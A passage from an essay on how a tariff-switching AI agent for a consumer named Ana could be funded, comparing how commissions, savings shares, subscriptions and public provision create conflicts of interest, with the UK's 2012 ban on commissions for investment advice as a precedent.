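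That comparison leaves out that energy companies have to recover the commissions, probably by charging everyone higher prices. If no agent accepted commissions, tariffs might fall by enough to cover the fee, but Ana can't make that happen by paying for a loyal agent on her own. This is an argument for a rule that binds all suppliers.

Other ways of paying for the agent create different conflicts. If energy companies paid the same commission on every tariff, the agent would have no reason to favour one tariff over another, but it would still earn more by switching Ana than by leaving her on her current tariff. If the agent took a fifth of what it saved her, it would favour the lowest price over the renewable power and predictable bills she also cares about. A subscription avoids both problems only if the agent's supplier doesn't also collect commissions.

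Subscriptions also exclude people who can't afford them, and £60 may matter most to those people. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest public provision or insurance coverage for such systems if they become socially important. A consumer organisation or regulator could run a basic tariff agent with public money, though it would have to earn people's trust to handle their data. Since Britain banned commissions on retail investment advice at the end of 2012, advisers have charged their clients directly. The ban removed a conflict of interest, but regulators later worried that people with modest savings were going without advice.
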